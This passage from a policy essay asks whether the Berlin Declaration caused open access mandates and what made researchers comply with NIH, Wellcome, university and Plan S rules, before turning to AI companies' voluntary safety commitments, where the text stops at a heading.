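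NIH did not need a new statute to require immediate free access, because the 12 months in Section 218 are an upper limit. NIH also relied on a right that federal agencies already had in the work they fund. An institution that accepts a grant gives NIH a permanent, royalty-free licence to publish the resulting manuscripts for federal purposes, so the licence exists before a publisher sees the manuscript. NIH now states this in its award notices and has authors confirm it when they deposit. Some commenters questioned the legal basis for using the licence this way, while others considered it fully consistent with the government's existing rights.

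The policy survived a change of president. NIH had first set it to start on 31 December 2025, the last date that White House guidance allowed. On 30 April 2025, three months into the second Trump administration, the agency's director moved the start up to 1 July, according to UC Santa Cruz's *NIH accelerates effective date for the 2024 NIH Public Access Policy* (2025). Whether the new rule applies depends on when the journal accepted the manuscript, so it also covers papers from older grants. NIH chose that test partly to avoid running two policies at once, which would have required administrators to work out which one governed each paper.

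A week after the policy took effect, NIH (2025) announced plans to limit how much publishers could charge its researchers for open access. Some major publishers were asking as much as $13,000 per article. NIH proposed to start the limit in January 2026, but it had not made a final decision when the University of Utah published *NIH proposes new limits on allowable publication costs*, a notice to the university's researchers.

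The deposit requirement was still in place in December 2026. On 3 December, NIH (2026) announced a forthcoming draft policy that would go further, "proposing that all NIH-supported researchers share research results through eligible preprint servers". The agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that many manuscripts are published only after long delays or not at all, which leaves the public waiting for findings it has paid for.

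Marcum (2026), in *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, reads the proposal as requiring researchers to post a preprint whenever they submit a manuscript to a journal. NIH had treated preprints as optional for years. Marcum, who sits on the board of a group that promotes preprints, thinks a formal requirement is necessary because voluntary guidance "has fallen short". NIH gave up on voluntary deposit for the same reason. However, the December statement does not use the word "require" for preprints, so the strength of the rule will depend on the draft and on how NIH responds to comments.

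A preprint mandate might also have a weaker legal basis than the deposit rule, because Section 218 covers only peer-reviewed manuscripts. Marcum wants NIH to treat preprints reviewed outside a journal as satisfying the statute. For other preprints, NIH would presumably have to rely on its general power to set grant terms, so a future director could drop the requirement without asking Congress.

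## Whether the declaration caused the mandates

Describing the history of open access as a ratchet implies that each step made an obligation stronger and was hard to reverse. Increasingly strict rules don't meet that description if the people who made them could easily relax them but haven't wanted to. It therefore matters whether a future NIH director could drop a rule without anyone else's approval.

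The idea that the Berlin Declaration led by a ratchet to today's mandates combines three claims:

1. Mandates came after the declaration.
2. Mandates came because of the declaration. Without it, funders and institutions would have adopted them later, in a weaker form or not at all.
3. Nobody could easily undo the mandates once they existed.

Any of these could be true without the others. Congress could have put a rule into law that the Berlin Declaration had not influenced, and the declaration could have inspired rules that funders later dropped.

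The funder mandates all came after the Berlin Declaration of October 2003, although one school at Southampton had required deposit in 2002. This order is weak evidence that the declaration caused the mandates, since most open access policies of any kind came after it.

### The follow-up meetings

The best evidence that the declaration had an influence comes from the conferences that followed it. According to Harnad, their purpose was to agree on a practical policy that signatories could adopt, and institutions that hadn't signed also sent delegates. The Southampton recommendation begins "In order to implement the Berlin Declaration institutions should" and uses the word "require" for deposit in the next clause, which documents a link between the declaration and a recommendation to make deposit compulsory.

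Harnad (2005) told a *Science* reporter on the day the Southampton meeting ended that several participants had already adopted the policy "de facto" (*Outcome of Berlin 3 at Southampton UK*). He named the CNRS, the Max Planck institutes, CERN, the University of Southampton and all 12 major Dutch universities. If he was right, organisations close to the declaration were well ahead of everyone else in adopting the policy.

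His list was generous, though. Staff who built the Max Planck Society's repository had told Harnad's mailing list that individual scientists and institutes decided how open their papers would be. Thirteen months after the meeting, its host, Southampton, had still not done what the delegates recommended. A correspondent pointed out that only Harnad's own department required deposit, and Harnad (2006), in *Universite du Quebec a Montreal becomes first North American University to sign*, replied that the university was "very near to adopting a mandate".

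Some organisations credit the declaration themselves. The Helmholtz Association's page on the *Berlin Declaration on Open Access to Knowledge in the Sciences and Humanities* calls it "the starting point" for the association's open science activities. A British government speech, *Open access research*, cites it as recognising how far the internet had changed the distribution of knowledge. Such testimony is some evidence of influence, but organisations like to trace their policies to a founding document, especially one they signed. Helmholtz's open science activities could also include much besides mandates.

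### Wellcome's plans came before Southampton

Robert Terry of the Wellcome Trust appears to link the declaration to the mandates. He typed the Southampton recommendation on 28 February or 1 March 2005. On 19 May, Wellcome announced that it would require deposit from 1 October (Open Access News, *Wellcome Trust mandates OA*, 2005).

The link weakens because Wellcome announced its plan four months before the Southampton meeting, so the meeting can't have given Wellcome the idea. On 4 November 2004, *Wellcome Trust statement on open access* (Terry, 2004) described a proposal that grantees "will be required to deposit" their articles within six months of publication. Wellcome had already set out its plans in a letter to the heads of all British universities. If anything, Terry brought the idea of a requirement to the delegates.

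The declaration could still have influenced Wellcome during the year before that letter. But *Funding the Way to Open Access* (Terry, 2005) explains Wellcome's policy without mentioning it. A journal's website had denied Wellcome's director access to a Wellcome-funded paper about progress towards a malaria vaccine. Wellcome's library advisory committee was already worried about subscription prices. Wellcome then commissioned two studies of the publishing market, and the second persuaded it that open access was the best way forward. It had also insisted on openness before, in the human genome project. An article for biologists might well leave out a declaration by research administrators, so the omission is only weak evidence that the declaration had no influence. However, the reasons Terry gives are enough to explain the policy.

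The similar wording of Wellcome's policy and the declaration doesn't show influence either, because both texts can be traced to the same meeting. Suber (2003) reposted Wellcome's position statement in *Wellcome Trust statement on open access* three weeks before the Berlin signing. Its two-part definition of open access is almost the same as the declaration's. Wellcome took that definition from a meeting that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had convened earlier that year. The same meeting produced the Bethesda Statement, which the Berlin signatories named as one of their models.

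NCSI's *OA mandated by funding agency* (2005), which circulated the day after Wellcome's mandate took effect, traces the mandate to a meeting in Maryland in April 2003 and never mentions Berlin. It says the funders at that meeting chose the "carrot" over the "stick", agreeing to pay open access journals' fees but not to require deposit. In the summer of 2004, the US House of Representatives and a committee of the British House of Commons both recommended requiring deposit, and Wellcome then put a requirement into effect.

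### Requirements had other sources

The British committee published its report in July 2004, nine months after the Berlin signing. Its members may have known about the declaration, but they can't have taken a deposit requirement from it, because it doesn't contain one. Harnad told the Science reporter that the University of Southampton had supplied the model for both the committee and the Berlin delegates. If so, their recommendations are similar because they share another source, a departmental rule from 2002.

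The design of the early funder mandates also suggests that they did not come mainly from Berlin. The Southampton delegates had in mind immediate deposit in a university's own repository. Harnad hoped American funders would copy that instead of NIH's policy, which allowed a delay and used one central archive. But when Congress made deposit compulsory in 2007, it kept both PubMed Central and a delay of up to 12 months. Wellcome also chose PubMed Central and allowed a delay of up to six months. If the Southampton recommendation had been their main source, these mandates would presumably look more like it.

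Swan and colleagues write that other funders began to follow after Wellcome's policy appeared. This again shows only the order of events, but copying is a plausible explanation, because a funder drafting grant conditions can learn more from another funder's conditions than from a statement of principle.

### Signatories with and without mandates

If signing led to mandates, signatories should have adopted them more often than similar organisations that didn't sign, and usually after signing. The cases below were chosen for their contrast and are not a representative sample.

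| Organisation | Signature | Rule on deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | October 2003 | Planned in 2003; internal rules still said "should" in 2014 |
| CERN | May 2004 | Required by 2006 |
| Université du Québec à Montréal | 2006 | None when it signed; a softer "directive" planned |
| University of Kansas | November 2011 | Faculty-wide open access policy already in place |
| Wellcome Trust | Not among the first 19 | Required from October 2005 |
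| NIH | Not among the first 19 | Required from April 2008 |
| Universitat Rovira i Virgili, Spain | Listed as a non-signatory in 2018 | Required |

CERN fits the hypothesis best. At Kansas, the policy came first. *Leading North American institutions endorse the Berlin Declaration on Open Access* (McLennan, 2011) quotes the university's provost calling the signing "another step forward" and Duke's librarian calling it "a logical extension" of Duke's long-held commitments. Institutions like these signed because they were already enthusiastic about open access. Others signed without adopting a mandate. In a comment on Intellectual Property Watch's *33 North American Institutions Sign Declaration On Open Access* (2011), Harnad wrote that not all of the same North American signatories had mandated open access, which was "really the only thing that counts", and called the rest "apple-pie approbation".

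Germany is the most awkward case for premise 2. Its large research organisations and its main research funder were all founding signatories, and the Max Planck Society looked after the declaration. The day after the signing, Suber (2003) excerpted a Nature report that the society was changing its scientists' employment contracts to make them return the copyright in their work to the society and, after a grace period, deposit their papers. That would have been a mandate from a central member of the Berlin group, two years before Wellcome's. Yet in 2014 the society's rules still stopped short of a requirement. Either the society dropped the plan or Nature had overstated how definite it was.

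German universities took the same soft approach. *Inhalte der Open-Access-Policies deutscher Hochschulen*, a poster comparing their policies, found 46 that referred to the Berlin Declaration and none with a deposit mandate like the one in Horizon 2020. The people who wrote these policies knew of the declaration, but they recommended open access without requiring it. *Understanding differences of the OA uptake within the Germany university landscape (2010-2020)* (2023) identifies a single German deposit mandate, which the University of Konstanz adopted in 2015. It led to a lawsuit over whether such a rule violates the freedom of science that the German constitution guarantees. Since 30 percent of the policies on the poster mention freedom of science or of publication, a legal obstacle probably explains part of the German pattern, and signing the declaration did not remove it.

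Money also seems to have prompted more of these policies than the declaration did. *Understanding differences of the OA uptake within the German university landscape (2010-2020)* (2022) reports interviews with staff at 16 universities that had a policy, and 12 interviewees said that a German Research Foundation project called "Open Access Publizieren" had triggered it. The foundation was a founding signatory, so the declaration may have had an indirect effect through it. But the resulting policies encouraged open access rather than mandating it.

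Spain appears to offer stronger evidence that the declaration led to mandates, but Spanish universities commonly signed with or without a mandate. *Monitoring compliance with governmental and institutional open access policies across Spanish universities* (2018) lists 14 universities with a mandate, and all but Rovira i Virgili had signed. In Universidades del G-9's *Informe 2020* (2020), a report by a group of nine universities, six had signed and three had mandates, so at least three signatories had none. Spain's national science law also requires open access, which gave universities a separate reason to write mandates.

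### What could slip back

Two setbacks in 2004 are consistent with the ratchet claim, because neither the United States nor Britain yet had an obligation in force that could be reversed. NIH turned the requirement that the House of Representatives had recommended into a request. In Britain, Pincock reported in *UK setback for open access* that the government had no plans to require deposit, despite its committee's advice. The committee then accused ministers of "unhealthy collusion" with the publishing industry, according to CORDIS's *UK government accused of 'kowtowing' to industry in scientific publications debate*. These episodes do count against the more optimistic idea that each recommendation leads naturally to a stronger rule. Deposit became compulsory for NIH researchers only after Congress intervened a second time.

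Plan S is better evidence against a ratchet. Its members postponed the start date and later adopted a softer joint strategy, which loosened the common standard without any member having to repeal anything. They could do this because they had agreed on the standard voluntarily and were free to agree on a weaker one.

NIH's deposit requirement comes closest to a policy that can be strengthened but not weakened, because Congress wrote it into law. But that law, Section 218, doesn't require immediate access, so a future director could apparently bring back a 12-month embargo without asking Congress. The second Trump administration started the no-embargo rule early, which shows that the officials in charge wanted it. Showing that the law protects the deposit requirement would take a case where a director wanted to weaken it and the statute prevented that.

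### How much the declaration explains

The declaration probably did little to bring about the two most important early funder mandates. Wellcome and Congress each had reasons and models that didn't depend on it, and both would very likely have acted without it. Its influence on European institutions is more plausible. The conferences gave advocates a regular audience of senior administrators, and an institution's signature gave its advocates a commitment to hold it to. That may have led some institutions to adopt mandates sooner, though the German record suggests that it was often not enough to produce a mandate.

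Premise 2 therefore holds only in the weak sense that the declaration may have helped some institutions move toward mandates, as others had already done. We cannot infer from this history that collecting signatures from universities or AI companies will lead to binding rules.

Better evidence could change that judgement. Wellcome's internal papers from October 2003 to November 2004 would show whether the declaration came up when its staff decided to require deposit, and the British research councils' drafts could show the same for the councils. For universities, someone could match signing dates in the official list of signatories with mandate dates in ROARMAP, then check whether institutions became more likely to adopt a mandate after signing than comparable institutions that never signed.

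Enthusiasm would still distort that comparison, because institutions that are keen on open access are more likely both to sign and to adopt mandates. A study could reduce this problem by looking at institutions that signed mainly because a Berlin conference came to their country, as many North American ones may have done in 2011. If they then adopted mandates faster than similar institutions in countries that had not hosted a conference, there would be stronger evidence than there is now that the declaration helped cause the mandates.

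## What made researchers comply

The argument's third premise is that enforceable requirements changed what researchers did more than signatures did. Most of the available measurements compare requirements with requests rather than with signatures. They still bear on the premise, because NIH's 2005 request went further than anything the Berlin signatories had promised. NIH asked its own grant holders for specific papers, gave them a website for depositing them, and spent about $1 million running the policy in the first year. If researchers mostly ignored that request, an institution's signature on a declaration is unlikely to have influenced them more.

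### NIH before and after the requirement

Researchers mostly ignored NIH's voluntary public access policy. Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006) summarises the agency's own finding that authors deposited 1,636 of the roughly 43,000 papers covered, or 3.8 percent, in the first eight months (2 May to 31 December 2005). NIH told Congress that lack of awareness did not seem to be the main reason. The few authors who took part were mostly relaxed about openness, since 60 percent of them allowed immediate release. In November 2005, nine of the 11 members of NIH's working group on public access voted to make deposit compulsory.

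Later figures come from NIH's 2009 notice, the journalist Richard Poynder's 2012 exchange with the agency, and Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014), which summarizes a report in *Nature*.

| Period | Rule in force | Share of papers collected |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2005 | Request | 3.8% |
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Request | 19% |
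| April to August 2008 | Requirement | 56% (estimate) |
| End of 2008 | Requirement | 49% |
| End of 2009 | Requirement | 70% |
| 2012 | Requirement | 75% |
| April 2014 | Requirement, with grant payments delayed for breach | 82% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The 43,000 papers in the earliest figure are eight months' worth of a total that NIH then put at 65,000 a year. By 2009 NIH was estimating 80,000 a year, which would lower the 3.8 percent to about 3.1. The 1,636 papers were also only those deposited under the policy, whereas the 19 percent covers papers "from all sources", which presumably includes articles that journals sent in themselves. The 19 percent is also an average over 32 months, so if deposits were rising during that time, the rate just before the requirement was higher.

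The 56 percent is a monthly estimate from the first five months of the requirement, when most of the papers were not yet public. It doesn't fit well with the 49 percent that Poynder gives for the end of the same year, so the 2008 figure is probably best given as "about half."

Even so, the jump is too big and too sudden for a gradual change in habits to explain. At 80,000 papers a year, going from 19 to 56 percent means going from about 1,300 papers a month to about 3,700. NIH did simplify its deposit system in June 2008, so the lead researcher on a grant no longer had to review every submission. But even before that, depositing a paper took authors only about ten minutes, and few had bothered.

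It is less clear how much of the increase came from researchers changing their behavior. NIH reported that the number of publishers agreeing to send articles straight to PubMed Central rose significantly after Congress acted. Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated in a comment on Poynder's article that more than 60 percent of the manuscripts on PubMed Central came from journals that deposited on their authors' behalf. Wise had an interest in showing publishers as helpful, but NIH also described publisher deposit as a way to reduce authors' work. The agency told Poynder that publishers deposited articles for visibility, to control which version appeared, or as a service to their authors. That service became much more useful once authors were required to deposit, so the requirement probably worked partly by giving publishers a reason to deposit for them.

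### How NIH finds a missing paper

A funder with 80,000 papers to track each year can't easily search by hand for those missing from PubMed Central, so NIH made researchers reveal them. Scientists list their papers in grant applications and progress reports to show that they have used earlier money well. Each NIH-funded paper they list needs a PubMed Central or submission number, so an entry without one shows that the researcher hasn't complied.

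Cameron Neylon, an open access advocate, thought this link to grant reporting was the main reason for NIH's high compliance, though he had not seen the system in use. An author could escape the check by leaving a paper off the list, but then the paper would not count in the author's favour.

When NIH finds a breach, the institute or centre that made the award writes to the researcher. NIH generally gives the grant holder a chance to correct the problem first. It can then monitor the grant more closely, attach special conditions, or bar the grant holder from new awards for a set period. When Poynder asked how often NIH had done any of this, the agency replied that it had funded more than 228,000 grants in five years and did not collect statistics on its compliance efforts.

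NIH therefore reached 75 percent compliance through a routine check, reminder letters and a threat whose use nobody could measure. In July 2013 it began delaying grant payments when researchers had not complied, and by April 2014 the rate was 82 percent. Physics Today attributes the gain to strict enforcement, but compliance had already been rising by about two points a year since the end of 2009, so perhaps half of the gain would have come anyway. NIH also kept no count of delayed grants, so nobody can estimate how much each delay raised compliance.

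### Wellcome and the last tenth of the grant

Wellcome offers a better test of sanctions, because it had a mandate for years before it punished anyone. It also paid the fees that open access journals charged, so researchers had little financial reason not to comply. Yet in March 2012 only 55 percent of the papers it had funded complied. According to figures from *Nature* that Poynder cites, 85 percent of those did so through the paid route. So about 8 percent of all Wellcome-funded papers were open because someone had deposited a manuscript without a fee.

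Robert Kiley, Wellcome's head of digital services, called the situation "simply not acceptable", and that summer the trust wrote to university heads to announce penalties. Lab News' *Open access policy strengthened by Wellcome Trust* (2012) reported them at the time, and LSHTM's *Wellcome Open Access policy and non-compliance* (2015), a library guide from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, sets them out in more detail:

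1. If a final grant report lists a paper that doesn't comply, Wellcome withholds the last 10 percent of the grant's transferable funds until every paper does.
2. Wellcome will not formally confirm a new grant or a renewal until the papers from the researcher's earlier grants comply.
3. Wellcome removes papers that don't comply from grant applications, so they don't count towards the applicant's track record.

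A researcher can lift the first two of these sanctions by making the papers open, and nobody loses money permanently by being late. The 10 percent rule also gives the university a reason to enforce the policy, which Kiley said was the intention. On a grant with £1 million of transferable funds, it puts £100,000 at risk, enough for a research office to chase a professor over a missing manuscript. The loss of track record, by contrast, affects the researcher personally.

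In the year to April 2014, Wellcome withheld 63 payments, and compliance reached 69 percent, up 14 percentage points from two years earlier. From 2013 to March 2015, it withheld payment 111 times.

Compliance also became harder during those two years, because from April 2013 Wellcome required a licence permitting reuse whenever it paid a fee. The like-for-like gain may therefore have been larger than 14 points. LSHTM warned authors that some publishers, including Elsevier, still offered them licences that broke the rule, and that some journals would not change a licence after publication. A researcher could therefore breach the policy by mistakenly choosing the wrong licence. Wellcome showed some leniency at first by paying for papers with the wrong licence.

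Other changes could have raised compliance without a penalty. The letter to university heads drew attention to a rule that many staff may have forgotten. The Finch report, an influential British review, had just described open access as the future of academic publishing, and more than 9,000 researchers had joined a boycott of journals that restricted free sharing. Wellcome and six other charities set up a joint fund to pay fees, but it seems to have started too late to explain the 2014 figure.

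With no comparison group, nobody can separate these influences cleanly. The order of events still suggests that the sanctions had the most effect, since compliance with Wellcome's policy was only 55 percent after more than five years of obligation and funding. Even with the sanctions, nearly a third of papers failed to comply in 2014.

NIH reached 75 percent compliance before it delayed any payments, a higher rate than Wellcome had after a year of withholding them. Poynder suggested three reasons for this: NIH was bigger, it chased researchers more actively, and it allowed an embargo of up to 12 months where Wellcome allowed six. If the second reason is right, a funder that checks every report needs little punishment. If the third is right, NIH did better partly because it asked less of researchers.

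### Universities with and without mandates

Before-and-after figures from a single funder cannot rule out other causes. Swan and colleagues instead compared 122 institutions that had adopted a deposit mandate by 2011 with ten whose policies did not require deposit. A program then searched the institutions' repositories for 347,880 articles that their researchers had published between 2011 and 2013.

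| What the repository held | Deposit required | Deposit not required |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, open to readers | 13.8% | 3.0% |
| Full text, closed to readers | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| A description of the article only | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Nothing | 74.3% | 90.0% |

Institutions with a mandate had a rate of open deposits more than four times higher than those without one. An earlier study by Gargouri and others found far higher rates, 60 percent with a mandate and 15 percent without, but about the same ratio.

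The comparison is weak, though. For the group without mandates, Swan and colleagues chose the ten institutions that published the most out of 142 with non-mandatory policies, and they acknowledge that these ten are not representative. Universities that adopt mandates may also have researchers who were already keener on open access. The program searched only the institutions' own repositories, so it missed papers that physicists and biomedical researchers had deposited in subject archives, which makes both groups look worse than they were.

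At universities that required researchers to deposit their articles in a repository, 74 percent of articles were missing from it. Most of these mandates were weakly enforced. At the University of Liège in Belgium, by contrast, 87 percent of articles were in the repository. Liège made deposit the only way for staff to submit their work for performance assessment, so researchers who wanted a promotion had to use it. The rule did less for public access, since readers could open only 37 percent of the articles and another 50 percent were deposited but closed.

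Open copies also appeared sooner where deposit was optional, on average 7.4 months after publication, compared with 11.9 months under a mandate. Swan and colleagues think that people who choose to deposit are eager to do so early, while those who must deposit see no reason to hurry.

### Which rules went with more deposits

Swan and colleagues then compared 98 policies to see which features went with a fuller repository. The clearest was the absence of a waiver. Where authors could not opt out of depositing, the share of articles with full text in the repository was about 1.9 times as high, after adjusting for five other policy features. Making deposit a condition of performance evaluation also went with more deposits, but only six policies in the original set did this, and the link was no longer statistically significant once the other features were included. Requiring immediate deposit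 made no detectable difference to the deposit rate.

These results are fragile. In their first round, Swan and colleagues tested 11 features against three measures of deposit, for a total of 33 correlations. Three passed the usual threshold for significance, and one or two would be expected to pass by chance. The result for waivers looked stronger in a second round, but Swan and colleagues had revised their scoring of the policies by then.

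Vincent-Lamarre, Boivin and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Open Access Mandate Effectiveness*, tested whether stronger mandates predicted more deposits of articles from subscription journals at 67 institutions, all of which had mandates. They measured strength using scores from MELIBEA, a directory that rates open access policies on eight conditions. The score only weakly predicted the rate of open deposits, with a correlation of 0.18, so differences in the score accounted for about 3 percent of the variation between institutions.

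They then changed the scoring to favour the conditions associated with more deposits, and the correlation doubled to 0.36. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because they tested the new formula on the same institutions they had used to build it. They would need to test it on other universities to find out whether it predicts anything.

Their findings on individual conditions are more useful. Deposit rates were higher under three kinds of rule:

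- **Deposit on acceptance.** Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues point out that a journal's acceptance letter has a date on it and arrives when the author has the final manuscript to hand. Publication may come months later, when the file is harder to find.
- **Deposit for internal use, usually performance evaluation.** Rank and salary often depend on evaluation, so researchers have a reason of their own to deposit.
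- **No opt-out from deposit, but a free choice about openness.** An author who worries about a publisher's embargo can deposit a closed copy without asking anyone. Where authors had to negotiate each exception, fewer deposited at all.

Although the last of these sounds paradoxical, it fits the other study, in which rates were slightly but not significantly lower where authors could not opt out of openness. Together, the two results support the advice that institutions with full repositories had given the Southampton conference, which was to be strict about depositing and flexible about openness.

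The evidence on timing is weaker because the two studies disagree about it, even though they use the same registry and publication years. They also share two authors, Gargouri and Harnad, and Harnad had long campaigned for immediate deposit. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues did not correct for testing many variables. They treat the agreement between 2011, 2012 and 2013 as replication, but the same universities with largely the same policies would probably look similar from year to year.

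### Funders with the same rule and different results

Winter's *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* describes a 2018 *Nature* article in which Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto examined about 1.3 million papers covered by the mandates of 12 funders in North America and Europe. About two-thirds of the papers were free to read. The share was about 90 percent for NIH and Wellcome, but only 23 percent for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

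Larivière and Sugimoto found that gaps in openness like this one depended more on the funder than on the discipline, even though biomedical researchers have a large shared archive and historians don't. They called this a "funder effect". What a funder did to enable and encourage compliance mattered more than the culture of the field.

Canada's three main research agencies share one policy, which requires free access within 12 months of publication. All three made compliance a condition of funding and had the same formal procedure for dealing with a breach. Yet about half of the papers funded by the health agency were open within a year, compared with only about a quarter of those funded by the other two. Larivière noted that NIH and Wellcome require researchers to supply links to open copies in their final reports, and said that no Canadian agency did. Winter corrects him on this point, saying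 that the health agency did ask for links, though it was unclear what would happen to a researcher who left them out. That agency had the best record of the three, as one would expect if checking matters, but three agencies are too few to prove it. The Canadian figures also understate compliance, because the policy allowed a paper to stay closed for its first year.

Larivière and Sugimoto emphasize infrastructure most. They cite the British research councils, where compliance rose by 20 percent or more between 2009 and 2016. Canada's experience is evidence against ranking infrastructure first. Canada had its own version of PubMed Central, but the health agency closed the repository in 2018 after researchers had deposited only 4 percent of funded studies there. A good repository makes a rule easier to follow, but it seems that somebody must also check whether researchers comply.

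Larivière and Sugimoto describe their data as "fraught in idiosyncrasies". They counted a paper as open wherever a free copy existed, including papers that would have been free without any mandate. Their 90 percent for NIH therefore does not show a rise from the 82 percent from 2014, which measures compliance with NIH's own policy.

### Why Plan S shows no measurable gain

*Galvanising the Open Access Community* (de Castro, Herb and colleagues, 2024) had the most careful design and the least encouraging result. cOAlition S commissioned the study to assess the coalition's impact. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. If open access grew by 8 percentage points among Plan S funders and by 10 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of Plan S would be minus 2 points, even though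 open access had increased.

De Castro and colleagues applied this to papers from 2015 to 2023, treating January 2021 as the starting date for most funders. The Plan S group consisted of five coalition members, from Austria, the Netherlands, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compared it with two groups of outsiders:

- national funders in Chile, China and New Zealand, whose policies did not follow Plan S;
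- funders in Flanders, Germany and the United States that had similar policies to Plan S but had not joined.

The study found no significant gain for the Plan S funders as a group. Open access grew slightly more slowly among them than among funders outside Plan S. The shortfall against the second group was small but statistically significant, and came mainly from rapid growth at the German funder.

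The study offers two explanations. The first is that it measured compliance too early. Many of the new rules applied only to grants awarded after January 2021, and research takes time to produce papers. UK Research and Innovation, which funded more papers than the other four members combined, did not start its policy until April 2022.

Their other explanation is that the Plan S funders had little room to improve. Often more than 80 percent of their papers were already open, and moving from 85 to 90 percent is harder than moving from 45 to 50. This is a serious problem for the method, which assumes that both groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy. A group near the ceiling can't improve as fast as one that starts far below it. The Polish funder fits this account. It started with 42 percent of its papers closed, cut that to 25 percent, and outperformed every comparison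 funder except Germany's on overall openness. But it is one funder out of five, and the authors singled it out after seeing the results.

Two features of the study's design also make it a poor test of whether mandates work. First, some of the outsiders had mandates of their own, including the American funder in the second group, the National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH. The study therefore measures what a stricter common standard added to existing policies and can't show what would have happened with no requirement at all. Second, it counted any kind of open access as a success. Plan S was meant to end delays, but a paper could count as open whether it became free to read immediately or, as it might have before Plan S, after a year.

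"Hybrid" open access, in which a subscription journal makes individual articles free for a fee, did grow faster among Plan S funders than in the Chilean, Chinese and New Zealand group. De Castro and colleagues attribute this growth to deals in which a group of libraries pays a publisher one price for both reading and publishing. These deals let an author comply almost without noticing. This resembles what happened when publishers began depositing papers for NIH's researchers, and suggests that mandates can succeed by changing what organisations around the researcher do.

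The Plan S result therefore only slightly weakens the premise that requirements changed behaviour. NIH's experience in 2008 is strong evidence that requiring deposit works much better than requesting it, and comparisons between universities support the same conclusion. The evidence for penalties is weaker. They may have added about 14 points at Wellcome and rather fewer at NIH, on top of requirements that already had some effect. The successful mandates differed from the many that researchers ignored mostly in having a routine check, tied to a report, grant or promotion that the researcher cared about.

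### Publishers' new fees

When NIH first required researchers to deposit their papers, some feared that journals would refuse to publish them. NIH answered in 2009 that, as far as it knew, this was "a hypothetical risk and not a manifest problem". Publishers still had the 12-month embargo to protect their subscriptions. When NIH removed the embargo in July 2025, several large publishers changed their terms within weeks.

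Authors Alliance's *An update NIH and publisher guidance* (2025) tracks the changes. The American Chemical Society introduced a $2,500 "article development charge" for authors who had to deposit immediately, wanted to publish in one of its hybrid journals, and had no agreement through their university. The charge did not cover full open access to the journal's version. After an outcry, the society waived it for NIH-funded authors who submitted by the end of August. Springer Nature told authors that the subscription route conflicted with NIH's policy and that they would have to choose paid open access. Elsevier deleted a page explaining how it would deposit papers for them.

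Wiley stopped depositing subscription articles and warned that authors who deposited before the embargo ended would violate their agreements. It later removed the warning. Authors Alliance, which advises authors on copyright, points out that Wiley's standard contract already allowed the US government to reproduce such work for official purposes.

NIH says authors can comply without paying a fee, according to Emory University's *NIH Public Access Policy*, and guidance from WashU (Washington University in St. Louis) explains that NIH's prior licence holds even if a publisher objects. But an author with an accepted paper may not want to risk a legal dispute with the publisher, and some will not have budgeted for a fee. NIH has exempted papers from grants that closed before July 2025, which helps some authors affected by the change. For the rest, Brown University Library's *Compliance challenges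 NIH public access policy* suggests asking the publisher to drop the embargo, or withdrawing the paper and submitting it elsewhere, which could mean going through peer review again.

Researchers can't always pay with grant money. NIH won't cover a charge just for depositing a manuscript, or one that authors owe only because NIH funded them. Authors Alliance doubts that the second rule would allow the chemical society's charge, although the society told authors that many grants might cover it.

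Many journals took no such steps. The University of Delaware Library's *NIH Public Access Policy Guidance* lists *Science*, *PNAS* and the JAMA journals among those that let authors deposit immediately without charge, but warns that publishers' terms have been changing rapidly.

The total cost could still be large. *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds* (Twenter, 2026) reports an estimate of potential article charges, with early-career researchers among those affected. *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* (Ryus and Melnick, 2026) raises the familiar objection that fees move the barrier from readers to authors. How much authors pay will depend on how many accept the publishers' reading of the rule.

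NIH has little direct power over these fees because its policy does not apply to publishers, as the agency told Poynder in 2012. But it can limit what grant holders spend. The cap on publication costs that it proposed in 2025 would push prices down if authors switched to cheaper journals or deposited manuscripts for free. If they kept submitting to the same journals, they would have to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

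## What AI developers have promised, and how far they have kept it

NIH can measure compliance by counting papers, but AI developers' promises are harder to check. Most of them cover work inside the company, such as testing a model or guarding its weights, and the companies have rarely had to report on it. The four main sets of promises since 2023 also differ in how firmly the companies committed.

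| Date | Commitments | Key wording | Company signatories | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Companies "commit" to eight things | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | None | None, though companies promised some public reporting |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Organisations "commit" to manage severe risks and publish a framework | 16 at the summit | A published framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Anyone can read the framework |
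| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Companies "should implement" four layers of oversight | 6 | None at signing; dates added in December | An external auditor that the company hires |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ten principles for "responsible development" | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others | None reported | None reported |

### Eight promises to the Biden White House

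Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, meaning have people inside and outside the company try to make them do harm;
2. share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and each other;
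3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to tell when AI has generated a picture or recording;
6. publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits and safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

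The July version covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Read strictly, it applied to nothing the companies were selling at the time. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This brought in companies well behind the leaders, even though their next models might not surpass the industry's best.

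The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House were intended as a stopgap until regulation arrived. They outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI because a government can revoke its own orders but not a company's promises. However, the White House had set up no way to check whether the companies were keeping them.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

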